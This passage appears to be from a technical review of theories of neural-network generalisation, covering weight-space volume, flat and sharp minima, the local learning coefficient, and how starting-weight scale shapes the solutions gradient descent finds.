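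The guarantee is much weaker when some training outputs are wrong. If an adversary alters m of the n outputs by a bounded amount, the bound rises to order W(wD + m)d/n. The proof adds a component that outputs a narrow spike at each altered example, memorising about m/D of them per layer. If m is a fixed share of n, the bound cannot fall below about W times that share. With 1% of outputs altered, the bound guarantees nothing for widths above 100, because it allows an error of more than 100%.

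### Where width defeats guess and check

These theorems give upper limits on the error. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that random weights that fit the data can still generalise poorly in a simplified task called matrix factorisation.

The goal is to recover an unknown matrix T from n measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries, when n is smaller than the number of entries. The matrix has low rank, meaning that a few rows are enough to build all the others. In the simplest case, rank one, every row is a multiple of the same row. If three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix of rank one are 1, the fourth must be 1 as well. The learner represents its answer as

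F = V_L σ(V_(L−1) σ(… σ(V_1))),

where the V's are weight matrices, σ is an activation function applied to each entry, L is the depth and k, the size of the inner dimensions, is the width. The training loss is the average squared error on the n measurements. The test loss is the same average over measurements perpendicular to all of these, about which the training data say nothing unless one uses the low rank.

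The theorem on width applies to activation functions that satisfy σ(−a) = −σ(a) and mild smoothness conditions, such as the identity, tanh and sine. The weights must be independent draws from a symmetric distribution that gives positive probability to values near zero, with the usual scaling by layer size. As the width k grows, the probability that guess and check achieves a given test loss approaches the probability that a single random draw achieves it without using the training data. For normally distributed weights, the difference between the two probabilities shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k.

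This follows from the Gaussian-process limit. Each column of F is the output of a fully connected network whose input is 1 in one position and 0 elsewhere. These inputs are perpendicular, and for an activation function with this symmetry the covariance between their outputs is zero, so the entries of F become independent normal variables as the width grows. In that limit, knowing three entries in the 2 × 2 example does not help predict the fourth. The proof does not apply to ReLUs, because they give perpendicular inputs positively correlated outputs, as in the earlier example with covariance 0.32.

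Depth has the opposite effect. As more random matrices are multiplied together, a single direction dominates and the product approaches rank one. Alexander and colleagues proved that the probability that guess and check gives a test loss above a constant times the training tolerance shrinks at least as fast as 1/L, where L is the depth. This result requires more assumptions: no activation function, a target of rank one and size one, normal weights rescaled so that their product also has size one, and measurements that roughly preserve the size of every matrix of rank at most two. It also depends heavily on the match between prior and target. A prior concentrated near rank one would presumably generalise poorly if the target had rank five.

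Alexander and colleagues restate an earlier theorem that gradient descent does well at large width. The theorem covers depth two without an activation function, and requires very small starting weights, with variance at most of order k^(−27/2), which is 10^−27 for k = 100. In experiments with 5 × 5 targets of rank one and 15 measurements, guess and check deteriorated to the level of a blind draw as the width grew, and improved as the depth rose to ten. Gradient descent achieved low test losses throughout, though less so in the width experiment with leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative sums instead of removing them. Because gradient descent again started from small weights, while guess and check used weights of the usual size, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of gradient descent from that of the small start.

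The width theorem also keeps the training tolerance fixed as k grows. It leaves open whether a stricter tolerance at each width could make guess and check work. Alexander and colleagues rule out that possibility only under stronger assumptions.

### Why the two sets of theorems are compatible

The favourable theorems require more examples as the network gets wider, whereas the matrix theorem allows the width to grow with a fixed number of examples. In the table above, 142,000 examples were enough for a network with scales and a width of 1,000. At a width of one million, the same number of examples would give an error bound of 3,900%, which is no limit. In the matrix experiments, the bound already gives no useful limit at a width of k = 5. A rank-one target needs only one hidden unit, but embedding it without scales in a network of width k fixes 5 + 5k weights. At k = 5 this is 30 weights,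 twice the number of measurements. This count is only a rough guide because the original bound is for yes-or-no labels.

Random solutions can generalise well even when the upper bound is uninformative. Extra width barely changed them in Peleg and Hein's image experiments, and even the infinitely wide posterior separated odd from even digits well. New digits resemble training digits, so the network's outputs on the two are strongly correlated even at infinite width. The matrix task, by contrast, measures success only in directions perpendicular to everything in the training set. Width is therefore most harmful where generalising requires structure that can't be inferred from similarity between inputs.

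### An exact solution for deep linear networks

*Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2022) calculates the posterior exactly for a related model, for any width, any depth and any number of training examples n smaller than the number of inputs d₀. The network has a normal prior on its weights, no activation function and one output, so it computes f(x) = θ · x, where the vector θ is the product of all the weight matrices.

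The training data determine the part of θ that lies in the directions the data span. The perpendicular part has a uniformly random direction, and the data can affect only its length. Without hidden layers, the two parts are independent under the prior, so the data do not affect the length either. Hidden layers make the two parts dependent, because the same weights contribute to both.

If width is much larger than both depth and n, and the weights have the standard scale, the strength of this link depends on a single number:

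λ = (hidden layers × training examples) / width.

Let ν be the squared length of the smallest fitting θ, multiplied by d₀/n. This is a natural estimate of the squared length of the true θ, because the data reveal only about n of its d₀ directions. The posterior variance in the unseen directions, relative to the prior, is ν/(1 + t), where t solves

(1 + t) e^(λt) = ν.

For ν = 4, the relative variance is 1 at λ = 0, so the data have no influence. It rises to 2.2 at λ = 1 and 3.5 at λ = 10 and approaches 4 as λ grows. In that limit, the posterior is the one that maximises the Bayesian evidence, as if someone had tuned the prior to the data.

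As in the matrix theorems, width weakens the influence of the data and depth strengthens it. In the formula, doubling the width cancels the effect of doubling the number of examples. But Hanin and Zlokapa call the large-λ limit optimal only in a limited sense, since the average prediction in unseen directions remains zero and only the estimate of its uncertainty improves. With a single output there is no rank to exploit, so depth cannot fill in missing values as it does for matrices.

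### From random weights to gradient descent

Of these theorems, only the result on matrix factorisation with small starting weights describes gradient descent. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that if bad solutions occupy an exponentially small share of the volume of weights that fit the data, a training method that generalises badly must be strongly biased towards them. They leave open the question of when practical methods have such a bias.

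If training reaches no part of the fitting region with more than R times its posterior probability, the chance of ending at a bad solution is at most R times the share of the volume that bad solutions occupy. In the earlier example that share was 2 × 10^−13, so training could favour bad solutions by a factor of up to 10^11 and the chance of ending at one would still be at most 2%.

This allowance is tiny for a network with many weights. If training concentrated the weights by only 1% in each of a million independent directions, R would be about 10^4,321. If noiseless gradient descent stops exactly at the edge of a low-loss region, as in the one-weight network, no finite R exists, because the edge has no volume. A useful theorem would have to bound R for functions instead of weight settings, and none of the theorems here does.

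## Measuring the volume around a trained network

Researchers can measure the volume around a single trained network, rather than the total volume of all solutions that fit the data, by checking how far the network's weights can move before its behaviour changes. This takes one training run and many evaluations of the network with altered weights, so they have applied it to networks far too large for guess and check, including a language model.

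### Flat and sharp minima

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which every setting has a similarly small error and computes almost the same function. At a sharp minimum, even small changes to the weights spoil the fit. They expected flat minima to generalise better because they take fewer bits to describe. Someone describing the network has to state each weight just precisely enough to land inside the region, and a weight that may vary twice as much needs one bit less. If weight i may vary by Δ_i in either direction, the description takes about

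−Σ log₂ Δ_i bits,

plus a constant. Apart from the constant, this is minus the logarithm of the volume of a box inside the region.

"Flat Minima" (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) introduces a training method that looks for low error and for a large box in weight space where the error barely changes. It was tried on 200 noisy points from two classes, where no method could get below 9.27% error. Ten networks trained in the ordinary way ended 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points above this limit, and ten trained with the new method ended at most 0.25 points above it. Searching for flatness can therefore help, but the experiment doesn't test whether ordinary training prefers flat minima.

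### The rescaling objection

The sharpness of a minimum depends on the network's particular weights as well as the function they compute. In a ReLU network, scaling up one layer and scaling down the next by the same factor leaves the function unchanged but can change the sharpness. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to show that almost any minimum has an arbitrarily sharp equivalent that computes the same function.

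A network with two positive weights, u and w, outputs w × ReLU(ux) and is trained to output 1 for x = 1, with loss ½(uw − 1)². Every network with uw = 1 has zero loss and computes the same function. The largest curvature of the loss at such a minimum is u² + w², which is 2 at (u, w) = (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), so the second minimum is about 50 times as sharp as the first.

Ordinary geometric volume does not solve the problem, because it can be infinite. The low-loss region in this example is a strip along the curve w = 1/u that gets thinner as u grows but never ends, and its area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues proved that the low-loss region around every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer also has infinite volume, unless all the weights in a layer are zero, so by this measure they are all equally flat. They also pointed out that a change of coordinates in weight space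 can make a flat minimum sharp, or the reverse.

Volume under the initialisation prior avoids these difficulties. P(f) is at most 1, and it includes all the weight settings that compute f, so it does not depend on which one training reached. It also stays the same if we change the weights' coordinates and convert the prior to match. P(f) does depend on the choice of prior, but the volume hypothesis is a claim about a particular prior.

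Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*, compared P(f) with flatness as a predictor of test accuracy. They trained networks on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR10. By adding different numbers of wrongly labelled images, they produced functions that fit the original training set but varied widely in how well they generalised. They estimated P(f) with the infinite-width approximation. Under SGD, functions with higher P(f) were consistently more accurate. Flatter minima also tended to be more accurate, but with much more scatter. When they switched a small fully connected network to Adam, the relation between flatness and accuracy largely disappeared, while the one between P(f) and accuracy hardly changed.

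In another run, a network reached zero training error on MNIST at epoch 140 (an epoch is one pass through the data). Its sharpness kept falling for hundreds of epochs while P(f) stayed constant. At epoch 639 the researchers rescaled its layers by a factor of 5.9. The sharpness jumped immediately, but P(f) changed only when further SGD steps moved the weights.

There is a theoretical reason to expect P(f) to predict accuracy. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function f that fits n training examples has an error of at most

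(ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / n.

This is the finite-list argument, except that functions with higher P(f) get a larger share of the allowed failure probability. The bound holds however one finds f, so it doesn't show which functions training finds.

### Measuring a region with random rays

For most networks P(f) is out of reach, and researchers measure the region around one solution instead. Huang and colleagues introduced the basic method in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*:

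1. Train the network and choose a loss cutoff. They used 0.1.
2. Pick a random direction φ in weight space.
3. Move the weights in that direction until the loss reaches the cutoff, and record the distance r(φ).
4. Repeat this for many directions (they used 3,000), and average r(φ)^n, where n is the number of weights.
5. Multiply the average by ω_n, the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1.

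The result is an estimate of V = ω_n E[r(φ)^n]. It includes only the part of the region that straight lines from the trained weights can reach without leaving the region.

The bad solutions used for comparison came from "poisoned" training, which adds a term to the loss that rewards wrong answers on a separate set of images. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, ordinary training gave a test accuracy of 97.1% and poisoned training 28.2%. Both networks started from the same weights and labelled every training image correctly. The regions around good solutions had at least 10^10,000 times the volume of those around bad ones.

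Such ratios can come from small differences in radius, because the volume grows with the n-th power of the radius, where n is the number of weights. In a network with 270,000 weights, the size of the one Huang and colleagues used for CIFAR10, a radius about 9% larger is enough for a ratio of 10^10,000.

They also used the idea to predict a failure. A network easily learns a circular boundary between two classes of points when the gap between them is wide. When they narrowed the gap, so that any circular boundary would pass very close to the training points and be a sharp solution, SGD no longer found the circle and instead drew boundaries around individual points of one class. This fits the claim that training rarely reaches sharp solutions, though a narrow gap could also make the task harder in other ways.

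### Why a typical ray falls short

The ray method greatly underestimates the volume of a region that is long in some directions and short in others. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with radius 1 along half of its axes and radius 10 along the other half. Its volume is ω_n times the product of the radii, which is 10^500. Along a direction with components φ_i, the distance to the edge satisfies

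1/r² = Σ φ_i² / R_i²,

where R_i is the radius along axis i. A random direction has about half of its squared length in each group of axes, so 1/r² ≈ ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.505 and r ≈ 1.41. Raised to the power of 1,000, this gives about 10^148. A typical ray therefore puts the volume about 352 orders of magnitude too low, because the short axes stop it long before it can make use of the long ones.

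The formula for V is still correct, but nearly all of the average comes from directions that lie almost entirely along the long axes, and fewer than one in 10^350 directions are like this. Using 3 billion rays instead of 3,000 therefore makes practically no difference.

Scherlis and Belrose reduced the error by drawing more rays in the directions where the region is long. They multiply each random direction u by a matrix P with determinant 1 to get v = Pu. They measure the distance r along v and use r^n/|v|^n in place of r^n to correct for the uneven sampling. In the example, the ideal P multiplies the components along the long axes by √10 and divides the others by √10, so every ray gives exactly 10^500.

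The true shape of a network's region is unknown, so Scherlis and Belrose estimate P from the running averages of squared gradients that the optimiser Adam keeps for each weight. A weight with small gradients can probably change a lot without much effect. A poor choice of P makes the volume estimate less precise but does not bias its long-run average. The chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most 10^−m, so the largest of several estimates for one network is almost certainly the closest to the truth. For one small network, constructing P from the exact matrix of second derivatives was barely better than no correction, but using only the matrix's diagonal worked much better. This surprised Scherlis and Belrose, who could not fully explain it.

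### Local volume under the initialisation prior

They also weight each ray by the initialisation prior, which keeps the volume finite even if some weights have no effect. They define the region by behaviour instead of loss. A weight setting belongs to it if the average Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) between the network's output probabilities and those of the trained network is below 0.01. This is close to the original definition of a flat minimum, which also required nearly identical functions.

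For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated chance of drawing a network from this region at random is one in 10^(3.6×10^8). That averages nearly 12 orders of magnitude, or about 39 bits, per weight, which is more than the 32 bits commonly used to store one. Either many of the trained weights lie far in the tails of the prior or the true volume is much larger than the estimate. Scherlis and Belrose say they do not know how close their estimate is to the true value.

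Comparisons between networks are more informative than absolute volume estimates. The local volume of Pythia 31M dropped quickly early in training and then declined smoothly, as would be expected if training starts from a common, simple function and moves to rarer, more complex ones. This decline is compatible with the volume hypothesis, which compares only solutions that fit the data.

Scherlis and Belrose also trained an image network with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR10, with and without poisoning. The poisoned network had the larger local volume for much of training but ended with the smaller one. The order reversed around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network's loss on new images began to diverge from the normal network's. They suggest that poisoning at first only slowed learning, and that the network later used its capacity to memorise. The poisoned network's final volume was also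 smaller when they measured behaviour only on ordinary training images, on which both networks performed well.

The rescaling objection still partly applies to local volume. P(f) adds up the prior probability of all the settings that compute a function, whereas local volume includes only those reachable along straight lines from one setting. In the network with two weights, (10, 0.1) and (1, 1) compute the same function, but the part of the strip reachable from (10, 0.1) has far less probability under a standard normal prior than the part reachable from (1, 1).

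### Better solutions with smaller volumes

Poisoned networks generalise badly and have small volumes, but networks that generalise unusually well can also have small volumes. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) asked why training on a small dataset never finds the better solutions that training on a large one finds, even though those solutions also fit the small dataset. They trained networks on different amounts of data and measured each network's volume using only the loss on the small dataset. They used the ray method with 500 directions, scaled each direction to the size of the weights in each layer, and did not weight the rays by the initialisation prior.

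A network trained on 60 MNIST images reached a test accuracy of about 67%, and one trained on all 60,000 reached about 98%. Both fit the 60 images, but on the loss surface of those images, the less accurate network had a much larger region around it. Training on the 60 images alone ended in this larger region, even though the larger volume went with worse generalisation.

Adding data changes which networks have the largest volumes. A network's region almost always shrinks when the loss includes more examples, and it disappears once the network no longer fits them. Networks trained on few images lose their regions this way, and the formerly small regions of the better networks become large by comparison. At every dataset size tested on MNIST, CIFAR10, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST, the networks trained on exactly that much data had larger volumes than those trained on more.

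On the image tasks, the longest radius shrank as a power of the number of training examples. For the main MNIST network the exponent was about −0.18, so ten times as much data reduced the radius by about a third. Because the network has roughly 235,000 weights, that reduces the volume by about 43,000 orders of magnitude.

The pattern failed on two other tasks, separating two interleaved spirals (the "swiss roll") and arithmetic modulo 97. With small training sets the results resembled those on images, but with larger ones training sometimes reached solutions with smaller volumes than those found with more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be many small regions of the same kind that together occupy more volume than a few large ones. The ray method cannot check this because it measures one region at a time. They also note that on these tasks the volumes varied about as much between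 seeds as between dataset sizes, so the failures may partly be noise.

These results also weaken the evidence from poisoning. Poisoned networks and networks trained on additional correct examples both have to satisfy constraints beyond fitting the original training set. Both end up with smaller regions on the original loss surface, even though the poisoned networks generalise worse and the others generalise better. Part of the difference in volume between good and poisoned networks may therefore come from the extra constraints alone. They probably don't explain all of it, because Fan and colleagues found that wrongly labelled examples reduced the volume more than the same number of correct ones.

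For a fixed training set, the old association between flatness and accuracy mostly held. On MNIST, smaller batches led to larger regions and higher test accuracy, as did sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that lowers the worst loss near the current weights. Flatness may help predict accuracy among solutions that different optimisers find on the same data, but may be misleading when the solutions come from different amounts of data.

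### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, looks at how quickly volume shrinks as the loss threshold falls. Let V(c) be the prior volume of the weight settings near a solution whose loss is within c of the minimum. For small c,

V(c) ≈ k c^λ (log(1/c))^(m−1),

where k is a constant and m a whole number of at least 1. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. In a bowl that curves upwards along all d weights, the radius grows as √c, so the volume grows as c^(d/2) and λ = d/2. Directions in which the loss stays flat make λ smaller. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, a small λ means that many nearby settings do almost equally well, so the network is effectively simpler than its number of weights suggests.

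*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a network with two weights, a and b, and the loss a²b². The loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, and λ is ½, compared with 1 for the ordinary bowl a² + b². If both weights lie between −1 and 1, settings with a loss below 0.0001 cover an area of about 0.22 for a²b² and about 0.0003 for the bowl.

Smooth changes of coordinates leave λ unchanged, so the rescaling objection does not apply to it. It also has a direct meaning in Bayesian statistics. The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of its unnormalised posterior probability. With n training examples and an average loss of L at the solution, it is approximately

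F = nL + λ log n.

The second term penalises a small volume. After n examples, the posterior concentrates on settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum, and these have a volume of about n^−λ.

Suppose solution A has λ = 50 and solution B has λ = 60. If they fit equally well, the posterior with 10,000 examples favours A by a factor of about 10,000^10, or 10^40. If B's average loss is lower by 0.001, the posterior still favours A up to about 117,000 examples, after which B's better fit outweighs its smaller volume. A Bayesian learner can therefore switch abruptly from a simple solution to a more accurate one as data accumulate.

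Because λ is a rate rather than a volume, the solution with the smaller λ need not have the larger region at a given threshold. If one region's volume is c² and another's is 10^−6 × c, the second has the smaller λ but also the smaller volume for every c above 10^−6. For this reason, Scherlis and Belrose prefer to measure V(c) itself. They find a λ of about half the number of weights, as for an ordinary bowl, whereas other researchers find lower values using the training loss. They suspect that the difference comes from their stricter definition of similar behaviour or from the prior's limit on flat directions.

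### Does training follow λ?

Researchers estimate λ by running a noisy sampler near the trained weights. According to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), early estimates reflected differences in effective complexity between networks trained in different ways. But the theory describes how a posterior changes as data are added, whereas training changes the weights while the data stay fixed. Levine calls it a central open question whether this geometry also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

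A recent test used grokking, or delayed generalisation. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units on addition modulo 53, from 100 seeds. The estimated λ peaked after the networks had memorised the training set, then fell as accuracy on new sums improved. Training accuracy barely changed during this period, so the fall reflects a move between solutions that fit the training data about equally well. The estimate closely tracked the loss on new sums, even though it was computed only from training data.

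This would be expected if training drifted towards solutions that the posterior favours, but it is not a test of the odds. The networks used weight decay, which could push them towards simpler solutions for reasons unrelated to volume. The paper's theory does not settle the matter either. For p possible numbers and K hidden units, it gives a λ of at most pK/2 for memorising solutions and K(3p − 1)/2 for typical generalising ones. The second value is about three times the first, which would make the posterior favour memorisation. However, the formulas are not directly comparable, since the one for memorisation treats the first layer as frozen, and generalising networks that use only some of their units would have a lower λ. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that a complete link between the posterior and SGD is still missing.

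In apparent contrast, Fan and colleagues found that the volume of the low-loss region in their networks shrank steadily during grokking, even as test accuracy rose. Both findings can be right, because λ can fall while the region at a fixed threshold shrinks. Cullen and colleagues saw signs of this late in training, when λ kept falling while the average curvature rose. The loss had become flat in more directions but steeper in the others. The Wang-Landau experiments, in which generalising solutions had the larger volume, measured a third quantity, the total volume over all regions. Whether grokking leads to a "larger volume" therefore depends on which of the three quantities one means.

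### Volume around a solution and the chance of reaching it

All of these methods start from a solution that training has already found, and none of them measures how often training finds it. In the one-weight network, even measuring the volumes of both low-loss regions perfectly would not show that gradient descent reaches the smaller one more often.

This difficulty remains even though the volume ratios between good and poisoned networks are enormous. If the good region is 10^10,000 times as large as the poisoned one in a network with 270,000 weights, training could still reach both equally often if it concentrated its final weights about 9% more tightly per direction in the poisoned region. The poisoned solutions also come from a different loss, and ordinary training has not been seen to reach them, so there is no frequency to compare with their volume.

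Scherlis and Belrose propose, as future work, a similar measurement for the starting weights, which would estimate the volume of the region around an initialisation from which training leads to a given behaviour. If the estimate covered all such starting points, their total prior probability would be the optimiser probability, and one could compare it with the volume of the region where training ends.

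## Experiments that change the starting weights

Researchers can also study which minimum training reaches by changing the starting weights. Some experiments rescale random weights or replace them with deliberately bad ones, and others change only the random seed. The starting weights can determine how well a network generalises, even among networks that fit the training data perfectly, but common training settings often remove much of this effect.

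### Lazy and rich training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, defined lazy training as training that stays close, from beginning to end, to the training of the network's linear approximation around its starting weights. Infinitely wide networks behave this way, but Chizat and colleagues showed that even a small network does if its scale is large enough. For squared error, training is lazy if

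‖h(w₀) − y*‖ × ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖²

is much smaller than 1. Here h(w₀) is the list of outputs at the start, y* the list of correct outputs, Dh the gradient of the outputs with respect to the weights, and D²h the rate at which this gradient changes as the weights move. Multiplying the network's output by α multiplies both Dh and D²h by α. The whole expression therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/α, provided that the starting output is zero or stays bounded.

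In a model with a single coefficient β = w₊² − w₋², both weights start at α and training has to raise β from 0 to 1. If α = 10, w₊ only has to grow to about 10.025, so the gradient of β with respect to w₊, which is 2w₊, hardly changes. If α = 0.1, w₊ and this gradient both grow tenfold. Training in which the gradients change this much is called rich.

Chizat and colleagues found that lazy training generalised worse. They trained two-layer ReLU networks to imitate a network with three hidden units and 100 inputs. The test error rose with the scale of the starting weights until it levelled off at the error of the linear approximation. Convolutional image networks also lost accuracy as they became lazy, so the researchers doubt that lazy training explains the success of deep learning.

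### From least squares to sparse solutions

For one simple model, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out exactly which solution gradient flow reaches from every starting scale. The model is a diagonal linear network,

f(x) = Σ βᵢxᵢ, with βᵢ = w₊,ᵢ² − w₋,ᵢ².

It can compute only linear functions, but it trains differently from ordinary linear regression. If every weight starts at α and training reaches zero loss, it ends at the fitting solution with the smallest value of

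Q_α(β) = α² Σ q(βᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

When α is large, q(z) is close to z²/4, so training finds the solution with the smallest sum of squares. As α approaches zero, Q_α becomes proportional to the sum of the absolute values |βᵢ|. Minimising this sum tends to give a sparse solution, one in which most coefficients are zero.

Suppose the only training example is x = (1, 2) with y = 2. Every solution satisfies β₁ + 2β₂ = 2. The solution with the smallest sum of squares is (0.4, 0.8), and the one with the smallest sum of absolute values is (0, 1). The solution (2, 0) is just as sparse, but its absolute values add up to 2 instead of 1.

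| Starting scale α | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 |

Small starts favour sparse solutions because each weight grows at a rate proportional to its own size and to its input. From a start of 0.01, the weight for the second input must grow 100-fold to reach 1. The weight for the first input grows half as fast on a logarithmic scale, so in the same time it grows only 10-fold, to 0.1, and its square is 0.01.

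A sparse solution generalises much better if the true function is sparse. If only r of the d true coefficients are non-zero, the small-start solution needs on the order of r log d examples, and the large-start solution needs on the order of d. With r = 5 and d = 10,000, that is roughly 46 examples against 10,000, ignoring constants.

However, the starting weights may have to be extremely small. With x = (1.9, 2) instead of (1, 2), the two weights grow at almost the same rate, and β₁ ends at about α^0.1, so α must be 10^−20 to bring β₁ down to 0.01. In a deeper model that uses cubes of the weights instead of squares, an α of about 0.014 is enough. Woodworth and colleagues proved that the small-start limit is the same for all depths from two upwards, but that deeper models approach it at much larger values of α.

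The relative sizes of the starting weights also matter, but only when the weights start large. Doubling the starting weights for the first input in the original example moves the large-start solution from (0.4, 0.8) to (1, 0.5) but leaves the small-start solution at (0, 1).

Sampling by volume also leads to the sparse solution as the weights shrink. Under a normal prior with standard deviation α, guess and check favours fitting weights with a small sum of squares, and for a given β the smallest possible sum of squares is Σ|βᵢ|. But with x = (1.9, 2), guess and check brings the average β₁ down to 0.01 at an α of about 0.02, whereas gradient flow does so only at 10^−20. So the posterior and gradient descent can agree in the limit and still give quite different solutions at any practical scale.

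Woodworth and colleagues found that width and starting scale act together in a related model that multiplies two matrices. At least for measurements of a special form, the starting output times the square root of the width determines which solution training reaches. A very wide network can therefore be lazy even if its starting output is close to zero. In their experiments with deep ReLU networks, the usual starting scales were at the edge of the lazy regime.

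### Delayed generalisation

Large starting weights can also delay generalisation instead of preventing it. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) used this effect to produce grokking on tasks where it does not normally occur. They multiplied the usual starting weights of a small network by a constant and trained it on 1,000 MNIST images. The network soon fitted the training images, but its test accuracy improved only much later. A text classifier that started at six times the usual scale fitted 1,000 film reviews within about 100 steps and began to generalise after about 1,000 steps.

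Their explanation rests on the overall size of the weights, w, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. For each w, they looked for the lowest training loss and recorded the corresponding test loss. Above a critical size w_c the training loss stayed near zero, but the test loss rose. A network that starts well above w_c therefore quickly finds a solution that memorises the training set. The loss is then almost flat, so only weight decay still moves the weights much. If its strength is γ, the weights shrink as w₀e^(−γt), and the network reaches w_c after a time

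t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / γ.

Halving the weight decay γ should double the delay before generalisation. Liu and colleagues confirmed this in networks that learned to imitate another network from 100 examples. Networks that started at twice the usual scale never generalised without weight decay, and when it was used, their delay was inversely proportional to γ. Networks that started at half the usual scale generalised quickly with or without weight decay.

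In these cases weight decay gradually erases the effect of the starting scale, so whether that scale appears to matter depends on when training stops. Weight decay cannot be the only cause of delayed improvement, or grokking, since a network that predicted a property of molecules showed it without weight decay. Networks that learn arithmetic can also grok from ordinary starting weights. Liu and colleagues suggest that these weights are already too large for the compact solution that arithmetic allows.

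### Rules and exceptions in transformers

The starting scale can also determine which rule a transformer learns from ambiguous data. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the symbols 1, 2, 3 and 4 stood for adding 5, adding 1, subtracting 2 and subtracting 8. The transformer received a number x followed by two symbols and had to apply both operations. The training data followed these rules for fourteen of the sixteen ordered pairs. For the pair (3, 4), it gave x − 6 instead of x − 10, and it omitted the pair (4, 3).

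Transformers with small starting weights output x − 10 for the test pair (4, 3), the result of applying the two operations. Those with larger starting weights output x − 6, applying the exception for the reversed pair, (3, 4). With still larger weights, deep transformers failed even on pairs from the training data. Zhang and colleagues found a similar shift from x − 6 to x − 10 in GPT-2, an early language model.

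They propose that a network with small weights has to build up its capacity during training and so learns the fewest separate functions that fit the data. They would expect learning the four operations to need less capacity than learning ten unordered pairs, and memorising every example to need the most. This is plausible, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the function prior, because larger weights also make attention in an untrained transformer more selective and so change the functions it is likely to compute. The tanh networks of Mingard, Rees and colleagues had the same complication, while Peleg and Hein avoided it by rescaling ReLU networks.

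### How training settings erase the starting scale

A more recent test on images also avoids the complication. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR10 with starting weights at scales from 0.1 to 2.5. The network uses batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's sum to a standard spread, so multiplying all the weights of an untrained network by a constant leaves its labels essentially unchanged. The function prior is therefore practically the same at every scale.

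With SGD at a low learning rate, all the networks fitted at least 99.5% of the training images, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest starting scale to 58.6% at the largest. The table gives the gap in test accuracy between the best and worst starting scales under different training settings, all with batches of 128.

| Training settings | Gap in test accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
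| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, strong weight penalty | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 |
| Standard tuned SGD with momentum, weight decay and data augmentation | 0.0 |

Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 at the low learning rate left the gap almost unchanged. Das and colleagues propose that the effect of the starting scale fades as the sum of η²/b over all SGD steps grows, where η is the learning rate and b the batch size. The longer training multiplies this sum by only about 17, whereas a tenfold increase in the learning rate multiplies it by 100.

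Their results for smaller batches fit this well. At the same learning rate and number of epochs, the sum is 64 times as large with batches of 16 as with batches of 128. Training with batches of 128 at ten times the learning rate should therefore roughly match training with batches of 16 at the original rate, and the gaps were similar, at 23.8 and 22.8 points. When both learning rates were raised another tenfold, the gaps were 8.1 and 9.7 points.

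Part of the gap probably arises because each step moves larger weights less, relative to their size. Under batch normalisation, weights 25 times as large have gradients 25 times as small, so the relative change from an SGD step is 625 times as small. Adam compensates for small gradients, which leaves a factor of 25. In any case, the function prior cannot explain a 26-point gap between networks that share it. But the gap disappears under the settings people normally use for such networks, which also gave the best accuracy, 94.2%.

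### Starts chosen to be bad

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, looked for starting weights from which SGD would find bad solutions. They first trained a network on several altered copies of each training image, all with random labels. They then trained it from the resulting weights on the original images with the correct labels. The table gives the test accuracy of ResNet18 on CIFAR10. In every case the network fitted practically all the training images.

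| Training on the correct labels | From a random start | From the bad start |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With a penalty on large weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With augmentation and the penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% |

Plain SGD moved the weights much less from the bad start than from a random one. The relative distance, which is the distance moved divided by the size of the final weights, was about 0.2 instead of 0.95. SGD apparently made only the changes needed to correct the training labels and kept much of the complicated function it started with. With augmentation, momentum and the penalty together, the relative distance rose to 12. Some of this increase may be an artefact, because the penalty shrinks the final weights and so inflates the relative distance.

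This experiment is not a counterexample to the volume hypothesis, because the optimiser probability averages over starts drawn from the initialisation prior, and that prior would practically never produce weights that had already memorised random labels. The equivalent in the one-weight network would be to place every start to the left of the peak and find that gradient descent always reaches function A.

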